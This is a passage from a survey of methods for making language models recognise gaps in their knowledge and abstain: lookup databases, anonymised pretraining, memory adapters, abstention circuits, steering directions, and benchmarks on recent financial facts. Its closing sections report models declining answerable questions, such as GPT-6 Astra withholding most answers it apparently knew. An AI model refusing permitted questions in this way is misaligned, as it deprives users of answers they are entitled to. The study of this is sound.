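Gao and colleagues paired half the test images with the wrong text. DUE then detected unreliable cases with an AUROC of 0.806 on MINA and 0.755 on MIND, compared with 0.759 and 0.721 for the best combinations of earlier methods. Most of this performance came from spotting the mismatched inputs, since the input side alone reached 0.790 on MINA. The following AUROC values are for correctly matched inputs, where errors could come only from the model.

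| Method | MINA | MIND | Time relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.578 | 0.514 | 1.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.496 | 0.525 | 6.0 |
| DUE, model side | 0.631 | 0.548 | 1.0 |

The model side beats the alternatives with no noticeable overhead, but on MIND it is only slightly better than guessing. Inferring an intention also depends more on judgement than on stored facts, so these tests provide little evidence about the knowledge boundary.

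Gao and colleagues call the model-side score epistemic, but it starts from the entropy of an averaged prediction, which is total uncertainty. The small network then learns from error labels which patterns of total uncertainty tend to accompany wrong answers, so in practice it works like the auxiliary heads that predict errors.

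## Moving facts into a memory that can be checked

Evidential layers and auxiliary heads use numbers inside the network to estimate which facts a model has learned. If the facts are stored in a separate database, a program can check for them directly. The model requests a fact, the program searches the database, and if the search returns nothing, this indicates a gap in the database, with no confidence score to interpret. An empty result indicates a gap in the model's knowledge only if the weights store no facts and the search finds every entry it should.

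### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models of this kind from scratch in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They later renamed the design the limited memory language model (LMLM). For a sentence such as "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", the model's weights store the general knowledge that people have birth dates, and a database stores the date itself. Each database entry is a triplet of an entity, a relation and a value, in this case (Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769).

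The model needs training text that shows where to look things up. GPT-4o first annotated a small set of passages, inserting a lookup before each fact. It could see the whole passage, so some of its lookups were for facts that nobody could have anticipated from the preceding words. The researchers briefly trained Llama-3.1-8B on the annotations and discarded the lookups that were hardest for it to predict. They then trained another copy of Llama on the cleaned examples and used it to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. These annotations also supplied the database of 54.6 million triplets about 9.5 million entities.

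In the annotated text, the date appears twice:

Napoleon was born on (lookup: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

Pretraining uses the ordinary next-token loss but excludes the first copy of the date, which is the value the database returns. Predicting the date from memory therefore does not lower the loss. The second copy is included, but by then the date is in the context and the model only has to repeat it. The loss also includes the query, so the model learns when to use the database and what to look up. The only change to the network is four new vocabulary tokens, which mark the parts of a lookup.

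### One fact in the database and one outside it

After writing "Napoleon was born on", the trained model produces a token that opens a lookup, then a query. Generation pauses while a small separate model turns the query into a vector. A program compares this vector with those of the stored entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The query's wording need not match the entry exactly. If the best similarity is at least 0.6, the program inserts that entry's value, here the date, and the model continues from there.

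Suppose the next sentence is about a composer who is not in the database. The model outputs a request for a birth date in the same way, but no entry reaches 0.6 and the program returns the word "unknown". The LMLM adds this word to the text and continues writing, although a system could instead tell the user that it has no record, or search elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues note that they did not train the model for this case, so it might write that the date is unknown or invent one.

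On T-REx, a set of incomplete factual sentences, they handled failed lookups differently and let the model complete the sentence from its weights, because the missing word might be common knowledge, which the database does not cover. A failed lookup may still signal that the model has reached the limit of its knowledge, but they report no test of abstention, so nobody has measured how accurate that signal is in this model.

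The signal also requires the model to start a lookup. In the biography tests, the researchers added 5 to the score of the token that starts one, which multiplies its odds against any ordinary token by about 148. On T-REx, they forced a lookup at the missing word. These results therefore don't show how often the model would look up a fact without help.

### Accuracy and deletion

Zhao and colleagues trained four LMLMs with 124 to 382 million parameters, and matched each with an ordinary model trained on the same text. They then compared the models' perplexity on held-out text. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. With real lookups, the LMLMs' perplexity was 1.98 points lower on average. This figure slightly overstates their advantage because it excludes the tokens in the queries and the lookup positions were fixed in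 advance. The LMLMs also had lower perplexity on a stricter measure that includes the queries.

In the table, the biography score is the percentage of claims that a trusted source supports. The T-REx score is the percentage of sentences for which the right word is among the first five that the model writes. Each cell gives the scores for the ordinary model, the LMLM, and the LMLM with its database switched off, in that order.

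| Design and parameters | Biographies | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 10.7 / 20.6 / 14.9 | 41.2 / 54.6 / 32.0 |
| Llama 2, 176 million | 10.1 / 30.6 / 11.3 | 46.3 / 54.1 / 34.9 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 14.4 / 23.9 / 10.4 | 44.9 / 58.7 / 36.4 |
| Llama 2, 382 million | 14.0 / 31.9 / 12.8 | 52.0 / 58.1 / 38.5 |

The largest LMLM scored nearly as high on biographies as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (34.0%) at about one eighteenth of the size, but roughly two thirds of its claims had no support. Zhao and colleagues also tested ordinary retrieval by giving a standard 355-million-parameter GPT-2 four Wikipedia passages with each prompt. It scored lower than the LMLM of the same size on biographies (20.1%) but much higher on T-REx (75.8%). They suggest that whole passages cover facts that the triplets miss.

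A database also makes it easy to remove facts. The TOFU benchmark has 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, and the task is to make a model forget 5% of this material. The result should be indistinguishable from a reference model that never trained on that 5%. Zhao and colleagues deleted the corresponding database entries for an LMLM built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama. A statistical test could then no longer distinguish the LMLM from the reference model, and performance on other questions did not fall. Negative preference optimization, which retrains the weights to forget, reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

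This shows that the database controls what the model can state about those authors, but not that the model abstains once the entries are gone. The comparison is with a model that never learned the facts, and such a model may well invent an answer.

### Queries made from hidden states

A written query has to name an entity and a relation, which is awkward for facts that depend on the rest of the sentence. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the written query. When the model produces the token that opens a lookup, the system searches with the hidden state at that position. The database holds short pieces of text copied from documents instead of triplets. Each piece has a vector, which is the trained model's hidden state at that place in the document. A lookup takes one extra generation step, and the returned text lengthens the context.

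To make these hidden states useful for searching, the researchers paired every marked fact in the training text with a question that it answers. Let f be the hidden state where the fact begins and q the hidden state at the end of its question. For fact i, training adds the loss

−log [ exp(fᵢ · qᵢ / 0.07) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ · qₖ / 0.07) ]

where the sum runs over all the questions in the same batch. The loss is low when a fact is much more similar to its own question than to the others. A matching term does the same for each question against all the facts. As in the earlier model, the next-token loss leaves out the facts themselves.

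Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters. With real lookups in a database of about 240 million pieces from Wikipedia, the smaller model had a perplexity of 11.8 on Simple English Wikipedia, and the larger had 10.5. The figures for ordinary models were 14.4 and 14.0. The table gives percentages for the 360-million-parameter models. PopQA here includes only questions about rare entities. The researchers also rebuilt the LMLM with more training text to make the comparison fairer.

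| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Rebuilt LMLM | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM, database off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

Searching with hidden states roughly doubled the LMLM's score on TriviaQA and almost quadrupled it on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. A version that also trained on web text reached 21.7% on SimpleQA. Feldman and colleagues point out that this matches GPT-4o mini and beats Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the benchmark is meant to measure recall from weights and their model looks its answers up. Deleting entries was again enough to pass the TOFU test.

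### Whether a nearest-neighbour search can miss

A search over 240 million vectors always finds a closest one, so it can report a miss only if someone sets a minimum similarity. Feldman and colleagues set it at 0.7, but their training loss gives that number no fixed meaning, because softmax again discards the overall level of the similarities. In a batch of two questions, if a fact has a similarity of 0.9 to its own question and 0.5 to the other, the fraction inside the logarithm is 99.7%. Similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 give the same fraction. The loss is therefore the same in both cases, but the fact's similarity to its own question is above the threshold in the first and below it in the second.

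There are two further sources of error. At inference, the system compares the model's hidden state with stored hidden states from other documents, while the loss compares facts only with questions. The index also compresses its vectors to save memory, which makes the similarity scores less precise. A usable threshold would therefore have to come from tests on facts known to be absent from the database. When nothing reaches the threshold of 0.7 that Feldman and colleagues use, the model guesses from its weights instead of reporting the miss, so that it can still handle facts the database lacks.

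### Near matches and faulty entries

False hits are harder to deal with than misses. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-parameter LMLM looked up the year he joined a club. The database returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model then wrote "2013". The system treated the lookup as successful, but the year came from the model's weights. A program could catch this particular failure by checking that the words immediately after the lookup repeat the returned value.

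It could not catch a wrong value that the model copies accurately. No sound database has a date for Neil Armstrong's arrival on Mars, but many would have one for his arrival on the Moon, and the two queries differ by one word. If the Moon entry passed the threshold, the system would answer the Mars question with July 20, 1969. An unmodified model can make the same mistake, but here a database entry would appear to support it.

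Feldman and colleagues found that most of their web-trained model's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry. Fewer came from failing to look anything up, and the model rarely misused a correct entry. Forcing a lookup before every answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. In neither of the two common errors does a lookup come back empty, so a model that abstained only after empty lookups would still give most of these wrong answers.

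Zhao and colleagues tried a stricter search that lets the model write only queries that exist in the database. This prevents malformed queries, but it also prevents misses, since every permitted query has an entry. With this search, the biography score of the largest LMLM fell from 31.9% to 23.5%.

Gaps in the database cause the opposite problem, because a failed lookup may involve a fact that is well documented elsewhere. A database built only from Wikipedia worked poorly for the web-trained model on ordinary web pages. Adding the web text raised the number of entries to 2.2 billion and improved the predictions considerably. A larger database should have fewer gaps, but it also contains more near neighbours for a query that has no true match.

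Entries can also be wrong, because the source was wrong or the annotator misread it. But a person can read and correct an entry, which is an advantage over a confidence score, and in Co-LMLM can also trace it to a document. Deleting an error may take more work than in the TOFU experiments, where the researchers knew exactly which entries to remove. A database of copied text may contain the same false statement many times.

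The deletion experiments would also be a good test of the boundary signal, because facts about the forgotten authors are certainly absent from the memory after deletion, while facts about the other authors are still present. Comparing the best similarity scores for questions about each group would give an AUROC for detecting missing facts and show how often a neighbouring author's entry is wrongly accepted as a match.

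### Facts that remain in the weights

With its database off, the largest LMLM still completed 38.5% of the T-REx sentences, about three quarters of the ordinary model's score. Some of these can be guessed without a stored fact, such as "actor" after "is an Indian". But the annotator also misses some facts, and the model trains on those as usual. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. In another experiment, they found that leaving values out of the loss kept the model from learning to predict them, so the omission works for the facts the annotator marks.

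When a model keeps some facts in its weights, it is harder to decide whether it should guess or abstain after a database lookup fails. Without its database, Co-LMLM answered only 0.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so abstaining after a failed lookup would lose almost no correct answers. On T-REx, it answered 27.4% correctly without the database, so always abstaining would lose more.

### Training on text without names

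In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried to keep facts out of the weights. They kept the architecture and replaced names in the pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184. A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but not across documents, so the model can follow who did what without learning lasting facts about real people. Numbers and dates stay as they are. At inference, the system replaces the names in the question and in any supplied documents, runs the model, and restores the names in its output.

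Without documents, these models could answer almost no questions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama design scored 3.8% on LAMA, the collection that includes T-REx, compared with 40.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. Part of this drop follows from replacing names with placeholders, because a model can't recall where PERSON74 was born. However, a version that received the real names at inference averaged 2.9% on closed-book questions, the same as with placeholders.

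The suppression depends on anonymizing the training text thoroughly from the start. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 34.1% closed-book accuracy with no anonymization, 20.9% when the researchers replaced half of the detected names, 9.0% when they replaced three quarters and 2.9% when they replaced them all. Continuing to train an ordinary model on anonymized text lowered its accuracy only to 28.5%, so the method cannot remove the facts stored in an existing model with little compute. The name detector also misses 10 to 13% of names, and a description such as "the 44th President" can identify someone without a name.

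Cohen and colleagues tested how such a model performs when it depends on retrieved evidence. In one experiment, both the ordinary and the knowledgeless 1.7-billion-parameter models received passages from Wikipedia. In another, searching was optional. NQ (Natural Questions) is another set of factual questions, and FEVER contains claims to verify. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result first and the knowledgeless model's second.

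| Dataset | Score with passages supplied | Abstained, passages supplied | Chose to search | Unsupported answers, search optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 35.7 / 44.9 | 11% / 19% | 41% / 56% | 21.5% / 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 / 63.4 | 10% / 17% | 38% / 49% | 18.7% / 11.4% |
| FEVER | 79.6 / 84.2 | 13% / 20% | 34% / 47% | 14.9% / 8.6% |

The knowledgeless model searched more, abstained more and gave fewer unsupported answers, but between 9 and 13% of its answers still had no support. The abstention rates cover all questions together, so they do not show whether the additional abstentions were on questions where the search had failed, as a boundary signal requires.

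The researchers separated the scores by search quality. When the search missed the passage with the answer, the knowledgeless model had an F1 of 62.7 and the ordinary one 54.3. Neither model simply abstained in these cases, or the scores would have been much lower. The correct answers presumably came from other passages or from guesses. Guessing is easy on FEVER because it has only a few possible verdicts.

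Training to abstain helped further. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one part of the LAMA training data, replaced its wrong answers on the rest with "I don't know the answer", and trained it again. Average precision was then 73.6% for the knowledgeless models and 52.7% for the ordinary ones, with recall of 22.8% and 19.9%. About a quarter of the answers the knowledgeless models gave were still wrong. Their advantage could also shrink with more training data. The largest training set had only 20 billion tokens, and bigger ones would describe more people in ways that survive anonymization.

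### A memory adapter that can answer "Unknown"

*Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) keeps the memory inside a network but separate from the main weights. The system stores facts about a user, such as their profession or what they had for lunch today, in a LoRA adapter attached to a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The adapter has 32 columns that can change, and a router assigns each kind of fact to one of the 496 possible pairs of columns. The system uses the same pair when someone later asks about the fact.

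A small controller decides whether to store a fact, how deeply and for how long. The depth is the number of training steps the system spends on writing it, from 20 to 150. The lifespan τ ranges from 25 to 20,000 days and makes each column fade:

strength after t days = original strength × exp(−t / τ)

With a lifespan of 25 days, 37% of a trace remains after 25 days and 2% after 100 days. With a lifespan of 20,000 days, more than 99% remains after 100 days.

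A second adapter learns to read this memory. The researchers write random facts at random depths, leave some slots empty, and train the reading adapter to produce either the stored value or "Unknown". The target is always "Unknown" for an empty slot, while for a written fact it is "Unknown" with a probability that falls as the depth rises. The main text gives example probabilities of 0.9 at depth 20 and 0 at depth 150. The appendix caps the probability at 0.55 to keep the adapter from always abstaining, so the 0.9 cannot belong to the final version.

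These labels have an advantage over those for an IDK token or an auxiliary head, because researchers wrote the facts into the memory themselves and know how strongly they wrote each one. With the other methods, they usually have to estimate what a model knows by questioning it. However, the output is still a learned response to a trace, and a slot holds no record that a program could inspect as it could a database entry.

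Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested the system on 4,584 questions about the simulated histories of 15 users. Some questions were about facts that were still valid, and others were about expired facts, for which the correct answer was "Unknown". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the fully learned system and for a version with a perfect router.

| Kind of fact | Valid facts recalled: learned / perfect router | "Unknown" after expiry: learned / perfect router |
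|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting, such as a profession | 34 / 33 | 78 / 81 |
| Repeated routine | 88 / 80 | 47 / 64 |
| Often revised, such as a current project | 93 / 81 | 21 / 34 |
| Very short-lived, such as today's lunch | 83 / 66 | 35 / 58 |
| Mentioned once, valid for some weeks | 71 / 82 | 60 / 58 |

The system can abstain, but not reliably. For facts that users often revised, it failed to answer "Unknown" in 79% of the cases where it should have. The comparison methods for continual learning, which protect old facts from new ones but have no separate lifespans, did much worse and almost never abstained on expired facts, even though each had its own reading adapter.

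The system recalls long-lasting facts poorly because each new fact resets the lifespan of the columns it uses. If a person's profession shares a column with what they ate for lunch today, that column starts to fade within weeks. In a sample of questions about long-lasting facts, the system had last written the fact an average of 537 days earlier when it failed and 19 days earlier when it succeeded. Giving such facts their own columns raised recall from 33% to 70% with a perfect router, but doubled the size of the memory. If the stored fact has faded, "Unknown" accurately describes what the adapter holds, although the benchmark counts it as an error.

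With the five kinds of fact weighted equally, the learned system scored 0.56 and a text database managed by a model of the same size scored 0.50. The database's score rose to 0.64 when the researchers supplied the true lifespan of every fact, and to 0.82 when a much larger model also read the entries. Much of the difficulty is therefore in deciding when a fact has expired, wherever it is stored.

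The test does not cover the simplest case, a question about something the user never mentioned. The reading adapter trained on empty slots, but a question about a new fact might not be routed to one. The learned router reuses an existing slot when a new fact's similarity to it exceeds 0.85, so "my sister's favourite fruit" could share a slot with "my favourite fruit". The main experiments also used placeholders in place of real things, so the frozen model had no knowledge of its own that could compete with the memory. With natural wording, the learned system scored 0.54 overall, and correct abstention on very short-lived facts fell from 35% to 24%.

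### Knowledge that is not a list of facts

Birth dates and professions fit into a database entry or a slot, but much of what people ask about does not. Zhao and colleagues limit the LMLM to facts about entities and consider ordinary retrieval better for long or unstructured material and for multi-step questions. They also worry that annotating broader knowledge as questions and answers would make the annotator invent facts. Co-LMLM allows a looser format, but each entry is still a short piece of text that answers one question.

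A failed lookup can reveal a gap in the model's knowledge only when the model consults the store, which it may not do for every claim or step of reasoning. When asked why an empire collapsed, the model might look up every ruler and battle successfully, then connect them with a false causal claim from its weights. It might also retrieve the lengths of two rivers and still get the comparison wrong.

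## Whether a changed architecture is needed

Added heads, uncertain weights and external databases are meant to supply something that a standard model lacks, but some researchers think it lacks very little. In their view, the model already holds a good deal of information about what it doesn't know, and it hallucinates because training and testing have taught it to answer anyway.

### Why guessing pays

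*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right about each of 100 obscure birthdays can expect 20 points if it always guesses, but gets none if it always answers "I don't know". Developers who tune and select models by such scores will favour the ones that guess.

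A developer could discourage guessing without changing the architecture by training the model with a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining scores zero. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. With a penalty of k points, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for three.

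But the argument assumes that the model has some estimate of its chances of answering correctly. Without one, a penalty could only teach it to abstain more often on everything, or on whole topics. So the dispute depends on what an unmodified model represents internally and whether that influences its behaviour.

### Signs of ignorance in unmodified models

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They divided each vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", and all other tokens. Just before the model writes its first token, they compute

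margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

A positive margin means the model prefers to answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did.

The unanswerable questions came from KUQ, where questions have no definitive answer; SQuAD 2.0, where the passage does not contain the answer; and MuSiQue, where questions require several documents, one of which is missing. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so ordinary token scores already help distinguish the two. Yet the models answered 30% of the unanswerable questions and abstained on 32% of the answerable ones.

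The incentive to guess explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why they abstain on questions that count as answerable. If they had only learned to prefer answering, they would seldom abstain on such questions. Some of these abstentions may be justified, though, because a small model may not know the answers.

To find which parts of a model produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and feed-forward part a multiplier between 0 and 1. They trained the multipliers to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once with pressure to open all the multipliers and once with pressure to close them. A part that stayed open despite the pressure to close promotes answering, and one that stayed closed despite the pressure to open promotes abstaining. About 5% of the parts in the median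 model belonged to one of these groups. The answering parts were concentrated in earlier layers than the abstaining parts, which were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering that had already built up.

The researchers then strengthened each group by up to three times. Separately, they trained a small network to determine from both groups' contributions whether to abstain. The results are averages over the ten models.

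| Intervention | Answered an unanswerable question | Abstained on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answering parts strengthened | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstaining parts strengthened | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Small network decides | about 25% | 12.7% |

Strengthening either group reduces one kind of error but increases the other by about the same amount, so it moves the threshold without improving the model's judgement. The small network does improve it, raising accuracy from 69.2% to 81.4%, mostly by reducing needless abstentions. The 25% in the table follows from that accuracy if the two kinds of question are equally common.

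The group names are also a simplification, because the answering parts seem to help distinguish the two kinds of question as well as push toward an answer. When the researchers removed these parts, switches from abstaining to answering (31.7%) far outnumbered switches the other way (3.4%), and AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when they removed randomly chosen parts.

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control, not of knowledge. But their remedy is an auxiliary head on a frozen model, like Gnosis and the uncertainty heads. The model already had the information, and they added a component to use it well. They did not compare this head with training the model itself to abstain. Their study also excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, so it does not cover facts that people know and the model doesn't, which are the most important case for a knowledge boundary.

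### Directions for missing knowledge

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, come closer to that case by using invented names. They wrote pairs of questions that differ only in one name, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. They averaged a model's hidden states over 64 questions of each kind and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a list of numbers they can add to or subtract from the hidden states while the model runs.

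In Qwen3-4B, adding the direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect. When asked about the last no-hitter by the Eco Tough-Guys, an invented baseball team, the unaltered model replied that no such team was recognized. With the direction subtracted, the model gave a date, June 15th, 2023. The direction thus acted as an internal signal that kept the unaltered model from making up an answer.

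Adding the direction also made the model decline more questions about real things, so this intervention too moves the threshold. The test questions had the same form as the questions that produced the direction, so the experiment does not show that the intervention works on other kinds of question. An invented name is probably also easier to detect than a missing fact about a familiar subject, because the model has never encountered the name, whereas a question about the year a famous footballer changed clubs contains nothing unfamiliar.

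Itai and colleagues also found directions for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests. The direction for missing knowledge had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the direction for ambiguity and 0.19 with the direction for harmful requests. The model therefore represents the three reasons for abstaining somewhat separately, but they overlap enough that changing one can affect how the model handles another. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model invented an actress for a film character who does not exist.

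### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A model could contain signs of its own ignorance without acting on them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on these signs, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Four models first had to choose an answer, and the researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities. The models then saw the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it abstained in the second, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or subject matter.

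To show that confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers altered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the hidden states over 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 questions on which that preference was weak. Adding a small multiple of this difference in the middle layers should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less confident.

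| Confidence of Gemma 3 27B | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered as far as tested | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Raised as far as tested | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without the intervention, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Moving that rate from 7% to 66.5% is a very large effect for a method that doesn't change the weights. However, the researchers chose the questions by how far confidence in the best answer exceeded confidence in abstaining, so the added numbers probably contain the preference for abstaining itself. The model answered far fewer questions when its confidence was low, but its accuracy on the ones it answered rose by only 5.5 points. Gemma's confidence was a weak guide to whether it was right (AUROC 0.62), so a model can act consistently on its confidence without reliably distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

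GPT-4o had the opposite problem. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.90 on similar questions, but it used that confidence poorly when deciding whether to answer. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it answered 43.4% of them and got 69.1% of those right.

The model could have done better by keeping only its 434 most confident answers. At least 81% of them would have been right, provided its AUROC was also 0.90 on these questions. In the first round it gave 637 right answers and 363 wrong ones, which makes about 231,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. An AUROC of 0.90 means that confidence ranks the wrong answer higher in a tenth of these pairs, or about 23,100. If w of the 434 answers were wrong, each would rank above the 203 + w right answers that were left out. That makes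 at least w × (203 + w) misordered pairs, so w can be at most 81.

The prompt may partly explain this, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. With one point deducted for each error, allowing GPT-4o to abstain lowered its score from 27 to 17 points per 100 questions.

### Abstention through instructions and training

The researchers also told the models how confident they had to be to answer. GPT-4o abstained more often as this threshold rose, so an instruction can change its behaviour without training. But it followed the threshold only loosely, and when its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even at a stated threshold of about 46%. Gemma almost never abstained under the same instruction until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to reword the prompt.

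Reinforcement learning can train a model to abstain when abstaining has a higher expected score than answering, if the trainer rewards an abstention less than a correct answer but more than an error. The model learns from its own successes and failures, so nobody has to list the facts it knows.

Guo and colleagues used rewards of this kind to train their marker of uncertainty, but two in five errors still went unmarked. Supervised training has had mixed results as well. Cohen and colleagues taught ordinary models to abstain, as a comparison for their knowledgeless ones, but the ordinary models still got nearly half of their answers wrong. Training clearly makes a model abstain more, but getting it to abstain on the right questions is harder.

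### Abstention on recent financial facts

A benchmark of dated facts makes it easier to check whether a model's abstentions match the limits of its knowledge, because the model cannot have learned a fact that became public after its training data ended. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,000 four-option questions about Chinese and American finance, sorted by the month each fact became public, from January 2023 to September 2026.

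The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell by about 50 points between the first and last four months of the thirteen-month test period. It reached its low level in June 2026. Four older models, trained before any of the tested facts became public, lost about 4 points on average, so most of Astra's decline reflects missing knowledge rather than harder questions.

In a separate test, the researchers allowed the models to reply "IDK" to the 1,800 questions from January to September 2026. Each model answered every question three times.

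| Model | Correct when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed to | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% |

Astra gave about 190 answers in 5,400 attempts, and about three were wrong. Terra gave almost 2,000 answers, and nearly half were wrong. If the only aim is to avoid false statements, Astra did far better.

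However, Astra's abstentions do not show where its knowledge ends. Suppose that, when forced to choose, Astra knew a share k of the answers and picked at random among the four options for the rest. Then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.538, so k is about 38%. When it could abstain, Astra correctly answered only 3.5% of the questions, so on this estimate it withheld about nine in ten of the answers it knew. The estimate is crude because Astra may have ruled out some options without knowing the answer, and abstaining on those questions would be reasonable. Still, Astra is close to the extreme case of a model that achieves high precision by answering almost no questions.

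By the same estimate, Terra knew about 17% of the answers but answered 36% of the questions. If each error loses a point, Astra scores 3.5 points per 100 questions, Terra 1.6, and Sol and DeepSeek about 6 each. The most cautious model is therefore not the best under this rule, although it would be if the penalty for errors were large enough.

OpenAI has not published the architecture of these models, so the cause of the difference is unknown. Astra may differ in its training, architecture or default instructions. Sol, Luna and Terra all belong to the GPT-5.6 family, yet their abstention rates range from 64% to 87%. Models now in use differ greatly in how often they abstain, but these results do not show whether a new architecture is needed.

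### Where trained abstention falls short

One objection to relying on training is that a model may learn to refuse questions it could answer, and there is good evidence for this. The ten models that Nguyen and colleagues tested abstained on about a third of the answerable questions, and Astra apparently declined most of the questions it could have answered correctly. But changing the architecture does not automatically give better results. With the IDK token, for example, Mistral-7B lost many of its correct answers on PopQA. The evidence for auxiliary heads is stronger, since the small network of Nguyen and colleagues cut needless abstentions by more than half without causing more wrong answers. However, that network had labels showing which questions were answerable, and the same labels might have improved the model itself.

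Another objection is that a model's written confidence can leave out much of the information in its internal signals. Kumaran and colleagues asked the models to rate their answers in words, and these ratings correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4 with the confidence calculated from token probabilities. The written ratings were worse than the calculated confidence at predicting whether an answer was correct, but they still helped predict when the models would abstain. In Gemma, a linear probe of the hidden states just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in written confidence and 58% in calculated confidence, and the two parts were largely independent.

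This favours reading the hidden states directly, but a richer confidence signal doesn't necessarily predict correctness better. Gemma's hidden states predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for its token probabilities. Gnosis did much better than token probabilities on trivia, but it used the finished answer and was trained on many labelled examples.

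Models also have trouble telling whether their uncertainty comes from an unclear question or from their own ignorance. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested 18 models on more than 3,500 questions from six datasets and found this problem in even the strongest models. High accuracy did not guarantee that a model could distinguish the two. The distinction matters because a model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and search when it lacks a fact.

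Current models fail at this, but that doesn't show that their architecture is the cause. Ren and colleagues improved the ability in two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning on synthetic data, without reducing the models' accuracy. The separate directions that Itai and colleagues found in another Qwen3 model suggest that it already contains information such training could use. Epinets and pair prediction can separate the two kinds of uncertainty in principle, but the evidence for them comes from classification and small artificial tasks. An auxiliary head that outputs a single probability of error would not help here.

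A model with one set of weights always has zero mutual information, which is a mathematical argument for changing the architecture, but mutual information is only one measure of ignorance. A model can learn to predict its own errors without comparing different weights, as Kadavath and colleagues showed with their value head. No experiment described here shows that disagreement between sets of weights identifies facts that a large language model lacks better than a trained refusal does.

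The missing experiment would train two copies of the same model on the same questions with the same rewards. One copy could abstain only in ordinary words, while the other would have an added token or head. Researchers would then compare how many correct answers each copy withholds at the same error rate. The main tests of the IDK token did not include this comparison, and the main tests of auxiliary heads used other detectors as baselines, not a model trained to refuse.
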